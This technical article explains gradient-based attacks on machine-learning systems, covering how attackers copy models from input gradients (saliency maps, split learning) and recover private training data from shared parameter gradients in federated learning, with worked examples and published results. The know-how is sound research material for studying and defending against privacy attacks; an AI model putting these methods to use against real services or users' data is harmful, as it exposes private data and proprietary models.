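# Gradient-based model extraction: recovering parameters and training data by matching gradients

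## What is a gradient, and who gets to see one?

Gradient-based model extraction is a family of attacks on machine-learning systems. A gradient is a list of derivatives that a system computes while it learns, or while it explains one of its decisions. An attacker who can see gradients searches for either the model or the training data that would have produced them. The model's owner may have paid a lot to train it and would like to keep it secret. The training data can include medical scans or messages that people typed on their phones.

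Two kinds of gradient sound alike but let an attacker recover quite different things.

### Parameters, loss and one step of training

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, in a way that depends on a set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network's parameters are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network can have many parameters; the image classifier that Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* had 193 million.

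Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If that probability is 50%, the loss is about 0.69; if it is 99%, the loss is about 0.01.

The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly and the rest stayed put. To lower the loss, training moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

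$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. In practice, the training program averages the gradient over a randomly chosen batch of examples, and the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, $w = (1, 2)$, and computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The training example is $x = (3, 1)$ and the correct answer is 3. The model outputs 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, which is 2 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals 2. The derivative for each parameter is the error times the matching input, so the gradient is (2·3, 2·1) = (6, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, the step subtracts (0.3, 0.1) and leaves the parameters at (0.7, 1.9). The output on the same example falls to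 4, and the loss falls to 0.5. Training a real network repeats this step many times, with more parameters and more examples.

### The parameter gradient and the input gradient

The gradient (6, 2) is a parameter gradient, because it comes from varying the parameters while the example stays fixed. Nothing stops one from doing it the other way round. Hold the parameters fixed, vary the input, and the derivatives of the model's output are (1, 2). This is the input gradient. (One can also take the input gradient of the loss, which in this example is the same list multiplied by the error: (2, 4).)

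The parameter gradient (6, 2) is the private training example (3, 1) multiplied by 2, and the input gradient (1, 2) is the model's list of weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation that a single input gradient of a linear model equals the full list of weights, however long that list is. Recovery is harder for deep networks, because the input gradient of a ReLU network changes from one region of inputs to the next, and a parameter gradient usually blends many examples. But the toy case explains why, in most of the research, people who try to recover training data generally work from parameter gradients, while people who try to copy a model generally work from input gradients.

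The two gradients also serve different purposes for honest users. Training needs the parameter gradient because it shows how to change the model to do better on a given example. The input gradient shows which parts of an input the output depends on. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that where the derivative with respect to a pixel is large, a small change to that pixel has a big effect on the score for a class, and that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object in the picture.

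### Copying a model and recovering its data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes both model extraction and data reconstruction as breaches of privacy. It defines model extraction as an attack that targets information about the model, such as its architecture or parameters, and data reconstruction as one that targets the content of the training data. Other sources use the terms more loosely. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts the reconstruction of training data among the possible goals of model extraction. An attack that recovers training examples from parameter gradients, when the attacker already knows the parameters, is specifically called gradient inversion.

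When an attacker copies a model, the original is called the target model and the copy is the extracted model (many papers say "victim" and "surrogate" or "substitute"). Judging the copy takes more care than judging a recovered photograph, which is fairly intuitive to compare with the original, because "a good copy" of a model might mean several things.

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals of model extraction. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the extracted model labels correctly. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted model and the target give the same label, right or wrong. Functional equivalence is much stricter, requiring the two models to produce the same output on every possible input.

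An extracted model can't have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity if the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An extracted model that reproduces all of its answers, including the 10 wrong ones, has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. One that labels all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%. An attacker who wants a free classifier cares about accuracy. An attacker who wants to use the copy to practice other attacks, such as finding images that the target will misread, needs it to reproduce the target's mistakes as well.

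A fidelity figure also means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images, on labels that the target supplied. Even when a copy had the same random starting parameters and data order as the target, it agreed with the target on only 93.7% of the test images and 65.7% of inputs made of uniform random noise.

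An attacker cannot recover a ReLU network's exact parameters from its outputs alone, because different parameters can compute the same function. For example, multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a hidden layer. Input gradients don't help, since two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives with respect to the input. The attacker can therefore recover, at best, one of many equivalent networks.

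Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks for which the number of output queries an attacker needs to determine the network's function grows exponentially with its width. They also proved that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when the weights of both are known, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. NIST reports this as a proof that extraction is NP-hard, but the theorem covers equivalence testing. These are worst cases, and a trained network may look nothing like them.

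### Where gradients become visible

Ordinarily, nobody outside the training process sees the gradients. A company that trains a model on its own machines computes them, uses them and discards them. The exceptions are systems whose design requires one party to send gradients to another.

Federated learning is the best-known setting in which participants share gradients, or updates computed from them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) as a way to train on photos and typed text without uploading either. The data stay on the phones, called clients. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to a random selection of clients. Each client computes an update from its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the updates into the shared model.

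In FedSGD, the simpler method, the client computes one parameter gradient over all of its data and sends that as its update. In FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues recommend, the client takes several training steps by itself and sends back the resulting parameters. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends anything back. The purpose was to save bandwidth, and FedAvg cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

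The choice matters to an attacker on the server. After a single step, sending the new parameters is equivalent to sending the gradient. In the example above, the parameters moved from (1, 2) to (0.7, 1.9), and dividing the difference of (0.3, 0.1) by the learning rate of 0.05 gives the gradient (6, 2). After 240 steps, the server has only the weight difference, which is the parameters after training minus the parameters before. That difference adds up 240 gradients, nearly all computed at intermediate parameter values that the server never receives.

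McMahan and colleagues knew that updates could leak data. In a footnote, they describe a language model whose input is a list of which words occur in a text. Its gradient is non-zero only for words that the user typed, so anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words those were. They expected image networks to be harder to attack, though still not safe, because their gradients mix everything together.

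Copying the model is hardly an issue in federated learning because, as *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) notes, all parties have equal access to the trained network. The server already holds the parameters but not the clients' data, and a client can keep the model it downloads.

In split learning, by contrast, no client ever holds the whole model. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a basic scheme in which a hospital runs the first layers of a network on its own scans, up to a "cut layer", and sends that layer's output to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and works backwards through its layers to the cut layer. It returns the gradient there to the hospital, which uses it to update its own layers. The server needs the labels to compute the loss, but in a U-shaped variant the hospital also runs the last layers, so the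 labels can stay there too. Split learning is appealing partly because it reduces computation for clients. In one comparison with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues report about 190 times less computation per client than with federated learning.

The server returns an input gradient, since the numbers at the cut layer are the input to its half of the model. This kind of gradient helps with copying, and here the client is the possible attacker. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin et al., 2023) studies a variant in which many clients train in parallel and average their halves. The server in that study does not reveal any predictions, but it still has to answer gradient queries, which are requests for a gradient at an input the client chooses, because the clients cannot train without the replies.

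Explanations of a model's decisions can also reveal input gradients. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter most to a decision, and the simplest way to make one is to compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Milli and colleagues point out that demand for such explanations is growing in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, often because the models are secret. A company that attaches a gradient-based saliency map to every decision is answering gradient queries from its customers, although the map contains less information than the raw gradient. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues keep only the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel, which discards the signs and two thirds of the numbers. Milli and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the raw gradient.

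An ordinary prediction service does not return gradients. Each request is an output query, in which the customer sends an input and gets an output. That output may be only the most likely label, the label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, or the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. Even the fullest of these outputs is small compared with a gradient. A standard input for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A full set of scores for that image contains 1,000 numbers, while the input gradient of a single score contains 150,528.

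### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows at the outset. In the definitions of NIST:

- With white-box access the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model and its training data.
- With grey-box access the attacker knows part of it, for instance the architecture but not the parameters.
- With black-box access the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside and can at most send queries.

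The labels "white-box" and "grey-box" don't always classify an attacker cleanly. A federated-learning server knows the whole model but none of the clients' data. This is grey-box access under NIST's definitions, but white-box under Zhao and colleagues' definition, which requires only knowledge of the model's internal structure. Li and colleagues apply both labels to one attacker, a malicious client that has white-box access to its own half of the network and grey-box access to the server's half, where it knows the architecture and loss function but not the parameters.

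## How is extraction written as an optimisation problem?

An attacker who holds a gradient and wants to know what produced it can make a guess, compute the gradient that the guess would give, and adjust the guess until the two gradients agree. This is gradient matching. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues write it as a minimisation over the parameters of the copy:

$$\min_{\theta'} D\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x),\ \nabla_{\theta'} L(\theta', x)\big)$$

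$\theta$ is the target's parameters, $\theta'$ the extracted model's parameters, $x$ an input and $L$ the loss. The formula omits the label, which the attacker also needs to compute the loss. The gradient on the left is fixed because the attacker has already observed it, while the one on the right is computed from the attacker's own copy and changes with $\theta'$. $D$ maps the two gradients to a single score, and the attacker searches for the $\theta'$ that minimises it.

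The attacker minimises $D$, so $D$ has to be a distance, smallest when the gradients match. Zhao and colleagues say that it measures "gradient similarity", but minimising similarity would favour the gradients that disagree most. Cosine similarity equals 1 when two gradients point the same way, so Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, minimise 1 minus the similarity. The simplest choice is the squared Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries.

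The formula also assumes that the attacker knows the example behind the observed gradient, because the same $x$ appears on both sides. A parameter gradient has one entry per parameter, so comparing gradients entry by entry only works if the copy has the same architecture as the target. Zhao and colleagues list architecture among the things that gradient-based attacks can reconstruct, but an attacker who uses this formula with an ordinary distance must already know it.

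Their other formula lets the data vary as well. In the same notation, it is:

$$\min_{\theta',\, S'} D\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta, S),\ \nabla_{\theta'} L(\theta', S')\big)$$

$S$ is the data that produced the observed gradient, and $S'$ is the attacker's guess at that data. The attacker now looks for the guesses $\theta'$ and $S'$ that together give the lowest score.

This joint formula covers three problems of very different difficulty:

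- In data recovery, the attacker knows the parameters and adjusts only the data. This is gradient inversion.
- In parameter recovery, the attacker knows the data and adjusts only the parameters, as in the survey's general formula.
- In joint recovery, the attacker knows neither and adjusts both.

Most research on parameter gradients aims to recover data. Valadi and colleagues write the objective with the same known $\theta$ on both sides and observe that it has stayed essentially unchanged since *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced it. The attacker Valadi and colleagues consider is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the federated-learning protocol but tries to learn the clients' data from what it receives. This server already has the model. Zhu and colleagues likewise take the model and its weights as "shared by default", and the attacker in *Exploring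 User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) sees the global weights along with the user's gradients.

### The search loop

For data recovery, the search in Zhu and colleagues' paper goes like this:

1. Fill a candidate input and a candidate label with random numbers.
2. Run the known model on the candidate data and compute the resulting parameter gradient.
3. Measure its distance from the observed gradient.
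4. Work out how that distance would change if each number in the candidate data went up slightly, and move all of them a little in the direction that lowers it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

To recover training data, the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the data to reduce the gradient distance, whereas ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on fixed data. To recover parameters, the attacker adjusts $\theta'$ instead, and joint recovery adjusts both.

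Step 4 requires second derivatives. The distance is computed from gradients, which are already derivatives of the loss, so the attacker has to differentiate again to find how the distance changes with the candidate. According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022), each round takes one forward pass through the network, two backward passes and an update of the candidate data.

A one-parameter model illustrates the loop. The model computes $f(x) = wx$, with loss $(wx - y)^2/2$, and the true values are $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and $y = 5$. The output is 6, so the error is 1, and the gradient with respect to $w$ is the error times the input, $1 \cdot 3 = 3$. Suppose the attacker sees this gradient, knows $w$ and $y$, and wants to recover $x$. A candidate $x'$ would produce the gradient $(2x' - 5)x'$.

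Starting from $x' = 2$, the candidate's gradient is −2, and its squared distance from the target gradient of 3 is 25. The candidate's gradient changes at a rate of $4x' - 5$, which is 3 here. This rate is the second derivative of the loss, taken once with respect to the parameter and once with respect to the input. By the chain rule, the squared distance changes at a rate of 2·(−2 − 3)·3 = −30, so the attacker should raise $x'$. A step size of 0.01 moves $x'$ to 2.3 and reduces the squared distance to about 15.4. With repeated, small enough steps, $x'$ settles at 3.

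ReLUs make the second derivatives difficult to use. The slope of a ReLU is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, so its second derivative is zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the kink. Zhu and colleagues require a twice-differentiable model, so they replaced the ReLUs in their image network with sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped curves. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, added to the difficulty because it estimates how the slope of the objective changes. This objective already contains first derivatives of the loss, so its curvature involves third derivatives. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, credit this point to Geiping and colleagues, who switched to Adam, a standard optimiser that uses only the slope.

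### When more than one guess matches

Suppose the attacker starts the same search at $x' = 0$. The distance there increases with $x'$, so the first step leads to −0.3, and the search ends at −0.5. The gradient at −0.5 also matches exactly, because the model's output is −1, the error is −6, and −6 times −0.5 is 3. With small enough steps, every start above 1.25 leads to the true input and every start below it leads to the wrong one. The distance is zero in both cases, so the attacker can't use it to tell which input the search has found, and a better optimiser wouldn't help.

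This happens because the gradient times the weight, 2·3 = 6, must equal the error times the output. An output of 6 with an error of 1 satisfies this, and so does an output of −1 with an error of −6.

Zhu and Blaschko found the same ambiguity in deep networks. They call two inputs that produce exactly the same gradient "twin data". Their analysis concerns a classifier with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, and a logistic loss. Let $\mu$ be the label times the output, so that $\mu$ is positive when the classifier is right. In a network with ReLU layers, multiplying a layer's weights by its gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives

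$$\frac{-\mu}{1 + e^{\mu}}$$

The attacker can compute this number and wants to solve for $\mu$. Only one value fits if the classifier got the example wrong, but two usually fit if it got the example right. For instance, $\mu = 1$ and $\mu \approx 1.6$ both give about −0.269. In a network without biases, an image with $\mu = 1$ has the same gradient as a copy with every pixel multiplied by about 1.6, and the copy is still recognisable. A second perfect match therefore doesn't always protect the data. However, the objective can have several global minima, which Zhu and Blaschko think explains at least part of why the search is so sensitive to its starting point.

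The gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, so it doesn't depend on their order. As Zhu and colleagues note, a batch of $N$ examples therefore has $N!$ equally good orderings, or 40,320 for eight images. The attacker can use any of them, although Zhu and colleagues suspect that the choice slows the search down.

If the attacker instead knows $x$ and $y$, the unknown is $w$. The gradient at a candidate $w'$ is $(3w' - 5) \cdot 3$, which equals 3 only when $w' = 2$. Its squared distance from 3 is $81(w' - 2)^2$, a parabola in $w'$, so the search reaches the minimum from any starting point. In one dimension, parameter recovery looks easier than data recovery.

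If the attacker knows only $y$, the solution is not unique. The values $w = 8$ and $x = 1$ also match, since the output is 8, the error is 3, and 3 times 1 is 3. So does every pair with $w = 5/x + 3/x^2$, for any $x$ other than zero. Larger models have the same problem, because a single gradient gives one equation per parameter, while joint recovery has to solve for every parameter and the data as well. An attacker would need several gradients, or outside knowledge about the data, to have any hope of a unique answer.

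### Dividing one gradient by another

If the model has a bias, the attacker can calculate the input directly. Suppose the model computes $wx + b$, with a true $b$ of 0. The output is still 6 and the gradient for $w$ is still 3. The gradient for $b$ is the error, 1. The attacker divides the gradient for $w$ by the gradient for $b$ and gets 3/1 = 3, the private input, without knowing $w$ or $y$ and without a search. The bias gradient also rules out the false match at −0.5, where that gradient would be −6.

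The trick also works on real networks. Zhu and Blaschko restate a 2018 theorem by Phong and colleagues about fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input. In such a layer, each row of the weight gradient is the layer's input multiplied by the matching entry of the bias gradient. If that entry isn't zero, dividing the row by it gives the input exactly, and if the layer is the first in the network, that input is the private example. The division fails if the layer has no biases. It also fails for a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights all over the image and adds up the gradients from every position.

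When the batch has more than one example, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a blend of the inputs. Suppose the first example has an input of 3 and an error of 1, and the second has an input of 1 and an error of 3. The averaged weight gradient is (3·1 + 1·3)/2 = 3, the averaged bias gradient is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the ratio is 1.5. That is a quarter of the first input plus three quarters of the second, in proportion to their errors. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) prove the general result that the shares always add up to 1, though some can be negative. Each neuron gives a different blend of the same few inputs. The blends don't identify the examples on their own, but they narrow the search, and Bouros and Liavas add them to gradient matching as a constraint.

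Data recovery and joint recovery are less distinct than they appear in the formulas. Someone who intercepts the gradient of a single example can sometimes compute that example directly from it, without ever having seen the model.

### Can parameter gradients reveal parameters?

The bias that let the attacker recover the input also makes the parameters harder to recover. An attacker who knows that $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, and sees gradients of 3 for $w$ and 1 for $b$, can work out that the error is 1, so $3w + b = 6$. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do $w = 1$ and $b = 3$. The earlier answer of $w = 2$ was unique only because there was one parameter to find.

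For any linear model with more than one parameter, the parameter gradient on one known example doesn't determine the weights. The earlier model with weights (1, 2) has parameter gradient (6, 2) when the input is (3, 1) and the correct answer is 3. An attacker who knows the example already knows that the gradient must be a multiple of (3, 1), so they learn only that the multiple is 2. This means the error is 2 and the prediction is 5, which an output query would also have revealed. Any weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 5$ produce the same gradient, including (0, 5). By contrast, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is (1, 2), which is exactly the model's weights.

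The gap grows with the size of the input. A linear model that computes one score from a standard ImageNet picture has 150,528 weights. To pin them down, the attacker would need parameter gradients for 150,528 suitably different images, against a single input gradient of the score. (The input gradient of the loss is slightly less generous. In the two-weight example it is (2, 4), and an attacker who knows the example and its label is left with two possible models, with weights (1, 2) or (−0.4, −0.8).)

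Deeper networks leak more through their parameter gradients. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a single output with a bias, and squared-error loss. The gradient of the output bias is the error. Dividing the other gradients by this error gives how strongly each hidden neuron responded to the known example, as well as the outgoing weight of every active neuron. This follows from the same layer-by-layer formulas that Zhu and Blaschko use to recover data. But most of the network's parameters are incoming weights, and the attacker learns only one equation about them per active neuron per example.

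Parameter gradients have an advantage over input gradients because they can differ between networks that compute the same function. For example, if a neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the gradients for the incoming weights shrink by a factor of 10 and those for the outgoing weights grow by the same factor. In principle, an attacker with enough parameter gradients could therefore recover the target's actual parameter values.

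Gradient matching needs nonzero gradients, but training drives them towards zero. Under squared-error loss, the whole parameter gradient is zero for any example the model predicts perfectly. In the two-weight example, this happens for every model with $3w_1 + w_2 = 3$. Weights of (1, 0) and (0, 3) both give a zero gradient, yet for the input (1, 1) the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks without ever quite reaching zero. When the probability of the correct class goes from 50% to 99%, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit shrinks by a factor of 50.

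This is close to fatal for the survey's general formula when the target fits its training data well and the attacker uses those same data. The observed gradients are then all near zero. An attacker could get a near-perfect score by training a fresh model on the data until it fits, without ever looking at the target, and the result would be an independent model. Examples that the target gets wrong are far more informative. (Zhu and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in data recovery, where a perfectly fitted example also leaves no trace, by running all their experiments on networks with random, untrained weights.)

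It is also unclear who the attacker would be, because everyone in federated learning already holds the model. This is true even in a variant that Zhu and colleagues consider, in which participants pass gradients directly to their neighbours without a central server. In split learning, a client lacks the server's half of the model, but the server does not share the parameter gradients of that half.

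The remaining attacker is an eavesdropper who intercepts the clients' uploads but not the model the server sends out. Even this attacker might not need gradient matching. If training started from a published model, and the attacker sees every update and knows the learning rate, they can compute the current parameters by subtracting each step in turn from the published parameters.

### The survey's examples of parameter theft

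Zhao and colleagues cite two attacks under the heading of direct gradient theft. They say these attacks extract parameters from gradients shared during training, but neither appears to fit that description.

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) attacks a prediction service that returns only the most likely label. The attacker starts with a pool of public data, sends a random selection to the target, and trains an initial copy on the answers. In each later round, the attacker picks the inputs about which the copy is most uncertain, narrows these to a varied subset, and keeps those most similar to inputs on which the copy and the target have disagreed. The attacker then trains the copy on the target's labels for them. In one experiment, Karmakar and Basu used 8,429 ImageNet pictures to copy a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The target classified 91.82% of test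 images correctly, and the copy 56.11%.

Marich uses gradients of the copy and never observes or matches a gradient of the target. To choose a varied subset of inputs, the attacker computes how the copy's uncertainty about each input would change with that input, then groups the inputs by the result. Karmakar and Basu note that public services hardly ever offer the gradients some other attacks require, and they assume the attacker sees only labels. They call a copy "distributionally equivalent" if its answers follow the same probability distribution as the target's, and the paper is not about distributed training.

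The other is D-DAE (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023), an attack designed to get past defences that falsify a service's answers before returning them. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) presents an attack with the same two components. One works out from the answers which defence the service is using, and the other uses a generative model to restore the clean answers, on which the attacker then trains a copy. The experiments included commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. This attack uses only the service's outputs, and D-DAE very likely does too. Zhao and colleagues also list D-DAE under gradient estimation, their category for attackers who cannot access gradients directly and must approximate them from outputs, which seems inconsistent with calling it direct theft.

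A formula that does describe copying a model by matching its gradients appears elsewhere in their survey, under attacks that exploit explanations. In terms of the copy's parameters, it is:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta', x) + \lambda\, D(E_\theta(x),\ E_{\theta'}(x))\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the attacker's average over examples. The first term trains the copy to predict well. In the second, $E_\theta(x)$ is the target's explanation of its decision on $x$, $E_{\theta'}(x)$ is the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets how much a mismatch between them counts. Here Zhao and colleagues do call $D$ a distance. If the explanation is a raw saliency map, the second term matches input gradients.

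Any customer of a service that explains its decisions could plausibly carry out this version of the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, points out that such a service can expose gradients while its parameters stay secret. The input gradient of a class score also doesn't have to vanish when the target fits an example perfectly. It has one entry per pixel instead of one per parameter, so the attacker can compare the target with a copy that has a different architecture.

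## Can a model be copied by matching its gradients?

In theory, an attacker who can request input gradients can copy some small networks exactly. For deeper networks, the attacker has to train a copy until its gradients resemble the target's. How well this works depends heavily on what else the attacker has, such as the target's predictions, real training data, or most of the target's layers.

### An exact algorithm for two-layer networks

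Milli and colleagues study networks with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, a single output and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\ 0)$$

Neuron $i$ has a list of incoming weights $A_i$ and an outgoing weight $w_i$. It is active on input $x$ when $A_i \cdot x$ is positive, and it adds $w_i A_i$ to the input gradient only when active. The boundaries where neurons switch on or off therefore divide the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell.

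Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1,\ 0) - 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\ 0)$$

The gradient is (2, 0) where only the first neuron is active, (−3, −4) where only the second is, (−1, −4) where both are, and (0, 0) where neither is. The attacker knows none of this and picks a random line through the input space. Suppose it is the line $x_2 = 1$, searched from $x_1 = -3$ to $x_1 = 2$. The search for a boundary goes like this:

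1. The gradients at the two ends are (0, 0) and (−1, −4). They differ, so at least one boundary lies between them.
2. The gradient at the midpoint, $x_1 = -0.5$, is (−3, −4). It differs from the gradient at the left end, so there is a boundary in the left half.
3. The gradient at the midpoint of that half, $x_1 = -1.75$, is (0, 0) again, so the boundary lies between −1.75 and −0.5.
4. Each further query halves the interval, and the search closes in on $x_1 = -4/3$.

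At that boundary the gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (−3, −4). The difference is −5 times (0.6, 0.8), which is the second neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights. The attacker continues to the right and finds another jump at $x_1 = 0$, from (−3, −4) to (−1, −4). This difference, (2, 0), is the same product for the first neuron.

The attacker can't tell from a jump which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. A neuron that computes $-5\max(-0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2,\ 0)$ would cause the same jump in the same place by switching off instead of on. Milli and colleagues determine the side by querying the output at $2h$ suitably chosen points, which gives $2h$ linear equations for the signs. In the example, the output at (0, 1) is enough to determine the second neuron's active side, because the true network outputs −4 there and a network with the mirrored neuron would output 0.

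An attacker with raw gradients could arguably skip these output queries. The network has no biases, so its output is the dot product of the input and the gradient. At (2, 1), for example, the gradient is (−1, −4) and the output is −1·2 − 4·1 = −6. In a network with biases, the gradients determine the output only up to a constant, and the attacker would need at least one output to find that constant.

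The copy that comes out of the example is

$$\hat f(x) = \max(2x_1,\ 0) - \max(3x_1 + 4x_2,\ 0)$$

It is functionally equivalent to the target, but its parameters are different, because the attacker recovers only the product of $w_i$ and $A_i$.

Milli and colleagues prove that the number of queries grows no faster than $h \log h$, where $h$ is the number of neurons. A random line crosses each neuron's boundary once, so the attacker needs $h$ searches. Each search repeatedly halves an interval, and the number of halvings is the logarithm of the ratio between the line's length and the spacing of the boundaries. The length grows as $h^2$ and the spacing shrinks roughly as $1/h^3$, so the number of halvings grows as $\log h$. The algorithm stops with an error if two boundaries lie too close together on the line or if one lies beyond its end. The attacker can make this as unlikely as they wish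 by searching a longer line at a finer resolution.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the input. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has 78,500 parameters. A query that returns a gradient and an output yields 785 numbers, so any method needs at least about 100 queries, and the algorithm's query count is within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. An attacker who gets only one output number per query would need on the order of 78,500 queries.

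The proof assumes that each $A_i$ has length 1, that no two of them point the same way, and that they are all linearly independent. Any network can be rewritten to satisfy the first two assumptions by moving the length of each $A_i$ into $w_i$ and merging neurons that point the same way. But linear independence restricts which networks the proof covers, because it rules out any hidden layer with more neurons than the network has inputs.

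Jagielski and colleagues note that nobody had implemented the algorithm when they built their own version, which works from outputs alone. They also explain why this kind of attack is hard to extend to deeper networks. A line through a deep network's input space crosses boundaries from many layers, and the attacker can't easily tell which layer a given boundary belongs to. The attacker also has only indirect control over what a neuron beyond the first layer receives. Small numerical errors in the first layer cause larger ones in the second. Milli and colleagues leave open whether their result extends even to three layers.

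### Training a copy on gradients and predictions

For their experiments, Milli and colleagues used a method that doesn't care about the shape of the network. The attacker trains a copy $\hat f$ to minimise

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\, H\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the input gradients of the target and the copy. $H$ is the cross-entropy between their predictions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The attacker therefore needs the target's prediction as well as its gradient, and in these experiments each gradient query returned both. The baseline attacker sent only output queries and trained the copy on the predictions.

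Milli and colleagues trained three target models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits: a one-layer network, a two-layer ReLU network, and a small convolutional network. They trained three more on CIFAR-10: the same convolutional design, VGG-11, and ResNet-18 (the last two are standard image classifiers with 11 and 18 layers). The attacker had 10,000 unlabeled images that the target had not trained on, and the attacker's copy had the same architecture as the target. The researchers measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 test images but did not report fidelity.

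| Target | Images | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network | MNIST | about 1,000-fold |
| Two-layer network | MNIST | about 100-fold |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | about 100-fold |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | at least 100-fold |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | about 10-fold, to reach 75% accuracy |

On MNIST, the copy of the convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the same design took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 output queries. Copying from outputs took 100 times as many queries on both tasks. A more complex model reduced the advantage of gradient queries.

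A single gradient query was enough to copy the one-layer network. Milli and colleagues explain this for a two-class model that outputs one probability, $f(x)$. Its gradient is the list of weights multiplied by $f(x)(1 - f(x))$, so an attacker who sees a prediction of 0.9 can divide the gradient by 0.09 to get the weights. But a one-layer model for ten digits has 7,840 weights, and the gradient of one class probability has only 784 entries. One query could determine all the weights only if it returned the gradients for all ten classes, which is more than a typical saliency map shows.

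Extraction with gradients seems to take fewer queries because each reply contains more numbers, not because it uses them more cleverly. If each gradient query returns one gradient and ten class probabilities, ten queries on MNIST return at least 7,940 numbers, while 1,000 output queries return at most 10,000. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, 100 gradient queries return over 300,000 numbers, while 10,000 output queries return at most 100,000. This doesn't help a service that charges or limits its customers by the query, because the attacker still needs fewer queries.

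A company might show customers a processed map instead of the raw gradient. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting gradients, and found practically no difference in how well the copies performed. This is expected for a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere and averaging changes nothing. The noise settings were a little odd. On MNIST they used noise with 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images, which should completely obscure the image. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18 they found no noise level that produced a sharp map, so they used noise with the same standard deviation as the images. They expect that enough noise would eventually make the copy worse.

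An attacker may not know the target's architecture. In experiments with mismatched architectures, gradients helped most when the copy was more complex than the target. A two-layer copy of the one-layer MNIST network needed 100 times fewer queries with gradients, while a one-layer copy of the two-layer network needed only about 10 times fewer at first. A VGG-11 copy of ResNet-18 also needed about 10 times fewer, but gradients hardly helped a ResNet-18 copy of VGG-11. Milli and colleagues say they can't tell which of those two networks is more complex.

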